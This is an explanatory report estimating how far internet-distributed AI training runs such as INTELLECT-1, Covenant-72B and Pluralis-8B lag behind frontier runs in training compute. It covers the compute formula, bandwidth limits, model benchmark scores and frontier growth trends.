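# When internet-distributed training could match frontier training runs

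## Training compute and training over the internet

Companies train large AI models in data centres, on thousands of chips connected by a very fast private network. Since about 2020, a smaller group of projects has trained models in internet-distributed runs, which use machines in many places, usually with many owners, connected only by the public internet. Frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, have so far all used data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest internet-distributed runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Internet-distributed runs had also grown faster than frontier runs, which raises the question of when they might match them.

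The answer matters to regulators because some laws attach duties to a model once its training passes a set amount of computation. These laws are easiest to enforce when the computation happens in a few very large buildings. The AI policy publication Transformer argues in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that a multi-gigawatt site is hard to hide. Regulators would struggle even to count thousands of scattered servers and home computers.

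### Counting the computation

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). Dante's *Divine Comedy* has about 100,000 words, or roughly 125,000 tokens.

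Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text, commonly 1 to 10 million tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The backward pass uses the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient value for each parameter, which measures how the total error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error.

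Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The distinction matters because a network with low FLOP/s can still reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

The standard estimate of training compute goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one input, and the result goes into a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the reason: each layer needs gradients for its parameters and also for its inputs, so there are two calculations of the forward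 pass's size. Two plus four is six, hence

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For example, the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says the model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, also written 6e22. Pretraining took 42 days, so the machines together averaged about 1.7e16 FLOP/s.

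The formula is approximate because it ignores the part of the work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is one example. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives about 3.3e24 FLOP. Calculations of the traffic between machines, however, must include all 671 billion parameters.

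### Why the usual method fails on a home connection

No single chip could do that much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers divide it among many. The simplest method is data-parallel training, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and takes a different share of the batch. Each machine computes gradients for its share, then the machines exchange and average their gradients. Every copy makes the same update, so the copies are identical when the next batch starts.

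Splitting a batch across machines this way does not reduce the quality of training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests this on a toy model by splitting one batch into four shards and comparing the averaged gradients with those of the unsplit batch. They agree to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. However, each machine needs enough memory for the whole model, its gradients and the optimizer's running records, a limit that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) stresses for very large models. Each machine must also send and receive a message about as large as the model after every batch. For INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, that message is 40 gigabytes.

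Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3 on home connections, which typically upload at around 60 megabits per second (Mbps):

- One update requires sending 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each and receiving as many back. At 60 Mbps this takes about 8 days.
- At full size a batch held about 63 million tokens (15,360 sequences of some 4,000 tokens), and 14.8 trillion tokens divided by 63 million makes about 235,000 updates.
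- 235,000 updates at 8 days each take some 5,000 years.

DeepSeek-AI finished pretraining in under two months on 2,048 chips in one cluster, which works out at about 20 seconds per update.

The 5,000 years covers only the time spent waiting for data, not the time spent computing. More volunteers would not shorten the wait, because each one has to send and receive the same full-size message. Sending 16-bit numbers would halve it to about 2,500 years. The example also assumes that a home computer can hold a full copy of the model, which at 32 bits takes up 2.7 terabytes, far more than the graphics memory of any gaming computer.

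Much larger batches let the machines exchange gradients less often, but this helps only up to a point, known as the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the best direction for the update, but beyond the critical size the extra precision improves training little, and most of the computation on the additional tokens is wasted.

By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI finds that a model could have only about 600 million parameters if home connections had to complete each exchange within ten minutes. Projects that train bigger models over the internet have had to change the training method so that machines communicate less often or send less each time, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier runs. But according to Epoch AI's 2025 study, which is more optimistic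 about the connections, the harder limit is how much computing power such projects could gather.

### One data centre, private fibre and the public internet

Writers use "decentralized" for two different things, which causes much of the confusion about this subject. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes "organizational" decentralization, where one company coordinates its own data centres, from "community-driven" decentralization, where independent people and groups pool their computing resources. The ordinary single data centre is a third setting, and the links between machines differ enormously across the three.

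| Setting | Example of a link | Time to send INTELLECT-1's gradients once, at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 3.2 terabits per second between servers (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 0.1 second |
| Several data centres of one company, on private fibre | 6 petabits per second between sites (a design by Epoch AI) | under 0.1 second, nearly all of it travel time |
| Servers on the public internet | 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 80 seconds to 11 minutes |
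| Home computers on the public internet | 60 megabits per second (Epoch AI) | about 90 minutes |

(The times are simple divisions of message size by speed, plus travel time for the private fibre. A real exchange takes longer, since data has to go both ways.)

The private-fibre design comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* People sometimes cite such plans as evidence that training can happen anywhere. Hardly any place in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts of electricity to one campus, but many gas-fired power stations stand idle for much of the year. So the design would put data centres next to 23 of these stations in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of new optical fibre.

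Epoch AI considers training a hypothetical model on this network, with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. This would take about 5e28 FLOP over 100 days. Batches of 1.1 billion tokens give 1.8 million updates, with just under five seconds for each. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites have to complete every exchange in a quarter of a second. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, and a link of 6 petabits per second moves the gradients, at 16 bits per number, in about 190 more. The exchange therefore fits within the limit using plain data parallelism between the sites, with no loss of quality.

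Distance is a minor obstacle if the owner can pay for network capacity. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But 6 petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the 5,000-year example. According to the study, such data centres "will not communicate over the internet".

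It remains theoretical at that scale, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can find enough power. Smaller versions exist. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training of this kind is not internet-distributed, because one large company owns a few big sites and any government could monitor the digging of the fibre routes between them.

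Only the public-internet setting matters for the comparison with frontier runs. A run belongs in this setting if its machines communicate over ordinary internet connections, whatever hardware they use. A node, meaning one participant's unit of hardware, may be a single gaming chip or a server with eight data-centre chips. INTELLECT-1 used eight-chip servers housed in data centres, but it belongs here because the servers were linked over the ordinary internet. Dong and colleagues put wide-area links at 10 to 100 times slower than the links inside a cluster. That estimate looks optimistic beside INTELLECT-1, whose best connection was 800 times slower than the data-centre figure in the table and whose worst was 6,400 times slower. Pooled machines also cause problems because they differ in speed and memory and drop out without notice.

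### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, one of the later stages that make the model useful, places much lighter demands on the network connecting the computers.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, such as one in mathematics, many times. A program scores each attempt against the others, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the machines generate attempts, which doesn't require gradients from other machines. They need only a reasonably recent copy of the model and a way to send back text, which is tiny compared with gradients. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copy may be 2 to 5 updates old, so a machine can keep generating attempts while the next version downloads. Epoch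 AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's internet-distributed reinforcement-learning run, the machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

Post-training used to take very little compute. For DeepSeek-V3, it took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting the extension to longer texts. Its share of compute has become more important with the rise of models that reason at length before they answer. According to an article in Transformer, this shift could push companies towards spreading their training out, though Erdil cautions in the same article that the new methods are still poorly understood.

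Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens no longer gives the total, because generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and the software may discard many attempts without learning from them. These runs also usually start from an existing model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished 32-billion-parameter model, so its size as an internet-distributed run includes only the compute that the volunteers' network added, not the compute used to train QwQ-32B. That figure is little evidence of whether the same machines could have pretrained such a model from scratch.

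## Which runs count as internet-distributed, and how large they have been

Internet-distributed runs produced only small models for their first few years. The record of larger runs starts with INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Its developers claim that it was the first such run with 10 billion parameters, as Dong and colleagues note.

The table below lists four pretraining runs, with training compute calculated the same way for each. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B and describe it in *Covenant-72B*, which also gives figures for Consilience, a model from the Psyche project. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained. A whitelisted run admits only participants the organisers have approved, while a permissionless run admits anyone who meets its technical rules.

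| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware of each node | Participants | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 October to 22 November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 1e10 × 1e12 = 6.0e22 | Server with 8 H100 chips | Up to 14 nodes at once, from 30 providers | Whitelisted |
| Consilience | First run 2025; "ongoing" in 2026 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion (uncertain) | 6 × 4e10 × 1.2e12 = 2.9e23 | – | – | Whitelisted |
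| Covenant-72B | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 6 × 7.2e10 × 1.1e12 = 4.8e23 | Server with at least 8 B200 chips | At most 20 nodes per round, at least 70 over the run | Permissionless |
| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 6 × 8.6e9 × 5e11 = 2.6e22 | Mostly a single consumer or workstation GPU | About 60 outside nodes at once, 330 over the run, plus the company's own | Permissionless |

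(The H100 and the newer, faster B200 are both Nvidia data-centre chips.)

Covenant-72B is the largest of the four, with about eight times the training compute of INTELLECT-1. At its release, Lidin and colleagues called it the largest collaborative run of its kind in both compute and parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained in a single cluster, used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

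Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 because it ran about four times as fast for about twice as long. Much of the extra speed came from newer chips. INTELLECT-1 had up to 112 H100s working at once, while Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributing nodes per round, or about 135 B200s if each node had the minimum of eight. Each Covenant-72B node processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions. That implies an average of 7e16 FLOP/s, compared with 1.7e16 over 42 days for INTELLECT-1.

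The Consilience figure is the least certain in the table. Lidin and colleagues list the model with 1.2 trillion tokens, but they also call the run ongoing, and the saved copy they tested came from what they call the first run. If that copy was trained on fewer tokens, its training compute would be proportionally lower, for example 1.4e23 at 600 billion tokens. At either token count, Consilience is larger than INTELLECT-1 and smaller than Covenant-72B, so the uncertainty does not affect which run is the largest.

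The formula gives 2.6e22 FLOP for Pluralis-8B, while Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08e22. The formula leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The table uses the formula for every run so that the rows are comparable. By the formula, Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, or about 15 times as much if the measured figure is used for Pluralis-8B.

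### Data-centre servers and consumer GPUs

The larger runs in the table used servers rather than the thousands of home gaming computers that people often picture when they think of training over the internet. INTELLECT-1's nodes were in up to eight data centres, in five countries on three continents. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14. Whenever a new node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current state of the model. Covenant-72B had even stricter hardware requirements, as each participant had to provide a server with eight of Nvidia's newer chips.

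Both runs had this requirement because every node held a complete copy of the model, trained it alone for a while, and then combined its changes with those of the other nodes. Covenant-72B's parameters take up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits each, not counting the gradients and optimizer state. The smallest GPU that Pluralis allowed has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Pluralis got around this by splitting the model into seven consecutive stages. Each node holds one stage, receives intermediate results from a node in the previous stage, does its part of the calculation and passes the results on. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage, so if one drops out, another can take over its work. This lets a machine help train a model too large for it to hold, but the nodes must communicate much more often.

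Pluralis-8B is therefore the best evidence so far about consumer hardware, but only 55% of its 330 contributor nodes used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090). Another 22% used L40S cards, which are made for data centres, and the rest used workstation cards. By late June the L40S was the most common model, at 35% of the nodes then connected. Half of the contributor nodes had download speeds above 703 megabits per second, and half had more than 504 gigabytes of RAM, which hardly any home computer has. Many of the nodes were presumably rented servers or machines in offices and laboratories.

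The company also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps alone. After that, it ran the first and last stages, which together contain 12 of the model's 32 layers, entirely on 24 of its own machines, and kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. According to Avraham and colleagues' per-stage figures for a stable part of the run, the middle stages, where outsiders took part, had 70% of the available computing power. If the company's machines in those stages were as powerful as those in the first and last stages, outside contributors supplied only about 44% of the total.

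The 2.6e22 FLOP total is not necessarily the most that such machines could do. Pluralis capped the number of outside contributors at 60, and the run reached the cap within two days. Over the following weeks, 612 clients, counted by internet address, asked to join, and 404 of them never got in. The company also turned away more powerful data-centre chips because it wanted to test the system under the hardest conditions. So the 18-fold difference from Covenant-72B is due partly to the weaker hardware and partly to the limits the organisers set.

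The number of participants is a poor guide to a run's size for the same reason. INTELLECT-1 used more than twice as much training compute as Pluralis-8B, even though it never had more than 14 nodes at once and Pluralis-8B had 330 contributor nodes. The projects also count different things. The 30 in INTELLECT-1's row are organisations and people who provided hardware. The 70 for Covenant-72B are identities registered on a blockchain. These identities can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues treat the number as a minimum. The 330 for Pluralis-8B are machines, which came from only 208 different internet addresses.

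### Runs that do not belong in the table

Whether decentralized training had come close to the frontier by 2024 depends on whether Meta's Llama 3 counts. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took 3.6e25 FLOP, 77 times as much as Covenant-72B. Dong and colleagues use Llama 3 as their example of "organizational" decentralization, in contrast to the "community-driven" INTELLECT-1. Meta used some 16,000 H100 chips connected by its own high-speed network rather than the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, makes the same distinction between company and community training, and Llama 3 belongs in the company category.

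INTELLECT-2 is harder to classify. Its participants worked together over the internet, but the outside contributors only generated attempts at math and programming problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). A trusted central cluster made every update to the parameters and sent the new versions out through relay servers.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Test results suggest that little of INTELLECT-2's ability came from the distributed training. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, QwQ-32B scored 76.6 and INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8. On the 2025 problems the scores were 64.8 and 64.9, and on a test of following instructions INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse, at 81.5 against 83.4. Jaghouar and colleagues say that large gains were hard to get from a model that had already had so much reinforcement learning.

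Only the compute added during the project's two weeks could go in the table, and the paper gives the ratio between the contributors' computation and the cluster's but no total. INTELLECT-2 is better treated separately, as good evidence that strangers can do most of the computation in a reinforcement-learning run. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, does not count as internet-distributed because the company trained it centrally.

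The start-up 0G Labs claims a record based on parameter count. Its model, trained with a method called DiLoCoX, has 107 billion parameters, about 50% more than Covenant-72B. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and a developer can run a very large model for just a few thousand steps to show that the software works, which takes little compute. To match Covenant-72B's training compute, a model with 107 billion parameters would have to train on about 740 billion tokens. It would also have to train over real internet connections to count as internet-distributed, and engineers often test these methods inside one cluster by artificially slowing its network, as Pluralis did before its public run. The table omits DiLoCoX-107B because its parameter count alone doesn't show that it met either condition.

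### Whitelisted and permissionless runs

INTELLECT-1's organisers knew who their participants were, which made the engineering simpler because the software mainly had to handle accidental failures. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and if a node sent none for six seconds, the others continued without it. This worked for single failures, but when four of twelve nodes dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

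A permissionless run also has to deal with participants who cheat. Someone might copy another node's work to collect a reward, or submit updates that damage the model. Covenant-72B handled this with a system called Gauntlet. In each round, a node trains its copy of the model for 30 steps on text assigned to it and uploads a compressed record of how the parameters changed. A program called a validator tests a sample of these updates by measuring the model's error on a little text before and after applying each one. It does this with both the node's assigned text and other text. An update that helps more with the other text gets a negative score, since the node probably did not train on its assigned text. The software also scales the updates to a similar size before combining them, so that a single participant cannot dominate the result.

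The validator accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted one and 16.9 made it into the model, so about three in ten submissions went unused. The surplus was partly deliberate, so that a replacement was ready whenever a node dropped out. The 4.8e23 FLOP in the table covers only the tokens that contributed to the model, and the participants must have used considerably more compute in total. Even with open admission, fewer nodes than planned were taking part in the middle of the run, and Lidin and colleagues had to stretch their training schedule.

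Contributors' work on INTELLECT-2 was easier to check because they sent back text. To check a text, a trusted machine ran the model over it and compared the internal results with a fingerprint that the contributor had to supply. Running the model over finished text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. Contributors did not know which attempts the validators would check, and the software expelled any node that failed a check.

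Pluralis ran most of its checks before a machine joined. A central service, the Authorizer, tested whether the machine had enough memory and a fast enough connection, whether other nodes could reach it, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigned the machine a stage of the model to work on and issued it a short-lived digital pass. Machines could check each other's passes without contacting the Authorizer again, but Pluralis could remove any participant by not renewing its pass.

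"Permissionless" therefore describes only who may apply. In all three of these runs, somebody operated a service that decided whose work counted. The organisers could also set rules that excluded most of the world's hardware, as they did for Covenant-72B, which required eight B200 chips, and Pluralis-8B, which did not allow them. The runs do show that a project can use machines whose owners it has never vetted. Covenant-72B did this at a larger scale than any whitelisted run in the table.

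### How good the models are

A model trained with a lot of compute can still be poor, particularly if the training method reduces communication. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on three of the internet-trained models and on three that companies or research groups had trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU, the best known of these tests, is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%.

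| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0e22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (saved copy from the first run) | Internet | 2.9e23, if 1.2 trillion tokens is right | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8e23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4e22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
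| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5e23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4e23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

(ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Training compute is again 6 × parameters × tokens.)

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, with a little over half the training compute. That is a good result for a model trained by strangers over ordinary internet connections. On HellaSwag and three other tests, it scored below both of the large cluster-trained models. Lidin and colleagues think differences in data and training recipe explain most of its lower scores. But data could also explain its higher scores, because Covenant-72B was trained on newer collections of filtered web text, and its last 14 billion tokens were a richer mixture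 that was more than a quarter instruction data. The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B alone can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. However, Lidin and colleagues also report similar gains on some of the tests in small experiments that kept the data the same, which is some evidence for the method.

Results were still mixed after further training to follow instructions. The chat version of Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.1% for K2's chat version and 10.7% for LLaMA-2-70B's. On grade-school mathematics it scored 63.9, above LLaMA-2-70B's 52.2 but below K2's 79.0. Overall, the largest run in the record produced a model in 2026 that was about as good as a strong open model from 2023.

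INTELLECT-1 trailed its contemporaries by somewhat more. When its developers put five worked examples before each question, its MMLU score rose to 37.5. In the same test, LLaMA-7B, trained with 4.2e22 FLOP, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B, trained with 7.8e22, scored 46.9. INTELLECT-1's training compute was about midway between theirs, but its MMLU score was much closer to LLaMA-7B's, and it scored below both on HellaSwag. Jaghouar and colleagues found the results promising for a model trained on a trillion tokens, but acknowledged that it was well behind the best models of the day, which were trained on ten times as much text.

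Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. This doesn't prove that distributed training failed, because several small models trained in ordinary clusters also scored close to chance in the INTELLECT-1 team's tests, including Falcon-7B at 26.2 and MPT-7B at 26.8. Consilience had also clearly learned something about language, as its HellaSwag score is far above chance. But INTELLECT-1 beat it on all seven of Lidin and colleagues' tests with about a fifth of Consilience's supposed training compute. Either the saved copy had seen far fewer than 1.2 trillion tokens, or the data mixture suited these tests badly, or the training went less well than it should have. The scores don't show which of these happened, but they are a good reason not to treat 2.9e23 FLOP as a measure of what the project achieved.

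Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B with the narrower goal of showing that training with unreliable machines follows the same course as training in a cluster. They compared its training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, with that of a reference run on dedicated hardware. The two curves stayed close together, with the reference run's loss slightly lower. When a large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. However, the reference run lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison suggests that the unreliable machines had little effect on the loss, but it can't measure the effect of compressing the model because both runs used the same compressed form.

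Pluralis also stopped training Pluralis-8B after 60,000 of its 154,900 scheduled steps. The full schedule would have covered about 1.3 trillion tokens. Developers normally reduce the size of the adjustments to the parameters gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final model. INTELLECT-1's team did this for the last fifth of its run. When Pluralis stopped, the adjustments were still more than half their peak size, so the final loss of 2.41 is probably somewhat worse than the same 2.6e22 FLOP could have achieved on a schedule planned for 500 billion tokens.

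## How large frontier training runs are and how fast they grow

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known in September 2026. The gap in training compute between the largest frontier run and the largest internet-distributed run, Covenant-72B, therefore looks like a factor of about 1,000. But this compares an outsider's reconstruction for Grok 4 with a figure based on the Covenant-72B developers' own parameter and token counts.

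### Estimating the size of a closed run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its staff fill in their model database, ranks three ways to estimate training compute. If a developer has published enough detail, staff count the operations, for example with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the utilization, which is the share of that top speed the chips reach in practice (typically 30% to 50% in large runs). If the developer hasn't disclosed the hardware either, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute they know.

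For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far the company had scaled up. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. An H100 can do roughly 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the total would be 8.9e26 FLOP at full speed and 2.7e26 to 4.4e26 at 30% to 50% utilization. Reaching 5e26 would take about 56% utilization. The difference could come from some use of 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on the same chip, or from a wrong assumption, since xAI's statements were vague and Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty.

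Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three confidence levels. Even at the highest level, an estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and at the lowest by a factor of 31. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by up to a factor of 3, the gap could be anywhere from about 350-fold to 3,100-fold.

Different methods give estimates of training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, that vary by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI worked back from test scores to 6.4e25 FLOP, using a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when its staff tested it on models of known size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a pretraining cost of about $200 million as an illustration. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that would buy 2e26 FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), an unofficial but detailed set of projections,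 gives around 6e26 FLOP.

The largest closed models of 2026 don't have even this kind of estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, found no reliable figures for recent models. It quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP to train. Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3e27 FLOP, assuming that a company could spare 300 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 200,000 H100s, for three months and run 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve the figure.

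A run of that size was physically possible. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could have repeated GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP, so the whole site could have done about 1.3e27 FLOP in three months. It is less clear whether any company chose to do such a run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, because it would have taken too many chips away from customers and experiments.

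If Nesov is right, the gap in 2026 is a factor of about 2,700. OpenAI, at least, would have had difficulty doing a training run large enough to make it much wider. Epoch AI estimates from the company's power capacity that it had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Using all of it on one training run for three months, at 40% utilization, would have produced about 5e27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit. So the published figures give a gap of 1,000, but the real gap is more likely to be a few times larger than it is to be smaller.

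### Fourfold, 4.8-fold or fivefold

The growth factor is the multiple by which the record training compute rises in a year. Most statements that frontier runs grow "fourfold a year" go back to a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which recommended four- to fivefold as a summary of several trends. The table's first six rows come from that study. The 4.8 comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and the 5 in the last row comes from Epoch AI's current summary.

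| Growth factor | Models | Period | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 1,200 |
| 5.3 | The ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 4,200 |
| 4.2 | The ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 1,300 |
| 3.3 | The ten largest, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 390 |
| 9.5 | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 77,000 |
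| 5.0 | The ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 3,100 |
| 4.8 | Frontier models | Since 2020 | 2,500 |
| 5 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 3,100 |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year, because the largest runs grew faster before about 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small for the hardware of the time, so researchers could scale them up cheaply until they reached about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The estimate depends even more on which models are included. Language models began with far less training compute than the largest AI systems. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year while they caught up, then about fivefold a year once they were the largest systems. The two AlphaGo programs, which learned the board game Go, used so much compute for their time that including them makes later growth look slow.

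The later figures of 4.8 and 5 don't show that growth has sped up, because Epoch AI's 90% ranges overlap. The range is 3.6 to 4.9 for the ten largest models since 2018, and 4 to 6 for frontier language models since 2020. The choice of rate still matters over five years, when fourfold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 1,000 (4⁵) and fivefold growth by about 3,100 (5⁵).

All these rates are trends across many models, but the gap depends on the single largest run. The record was 3e23 FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP a little over five years later, about 1,700 times as much, so the record grew 4.3-fold a year. If a run of 1.3e27 FLOP took the record in mid-2026, the average since GPT-3 would be almost exactly fourfold a year. Two endpoints are weak evidence, particularly when Grok 4's figure is so uncertain, but the record has grown closer to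 fourfold than fivefold a year.

### What could slow the growth

Developers have raised training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Together these give 3.6-fold annual growth in compute, less than the direct estimate of 4.2-fold, because many models lack data on some of these factors. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth.

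According to Epoch AI, frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but extending them beyond about nine months becomes counterproductive. For a given release date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and older chips. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that better hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Each year's delay in starting therefore makes every dollar about four times as productive. What a run of T years achieves is proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T, which is greatest when T is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. By this measure, an 18-month run would achieve less than a four-month one.

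On current trends, frontier runs reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stayed fixed and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from fourfold to about 2.9-fold, or from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. After five years, the largest run would be about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have been, which is a bigger difference than that between fourfold and fivefold growth.

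Developers can make up for the limit on run length with more hardware, and they seem to be doing so. Lee expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, compared with just over 20 at the largest site two years earlier. That is about 3.4-fold growth a year from hardware alone, faster than the 2.4-fold or so a year that more and better chips have together contributed since 2018. OpenAI's total capacity has grown at a similar pace, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. With hardware growing this fast, the limit on run length would slow the growth of frontier training runs moderately at most.

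Another limit comes from moving data within and between chips. To finish a bigger run in the same time, a developer has to use more chips and give each one a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP and about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so with small enough pieces the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that, with 2024 technology, three-month runs above about 2e28 FLOP would be inefficient.

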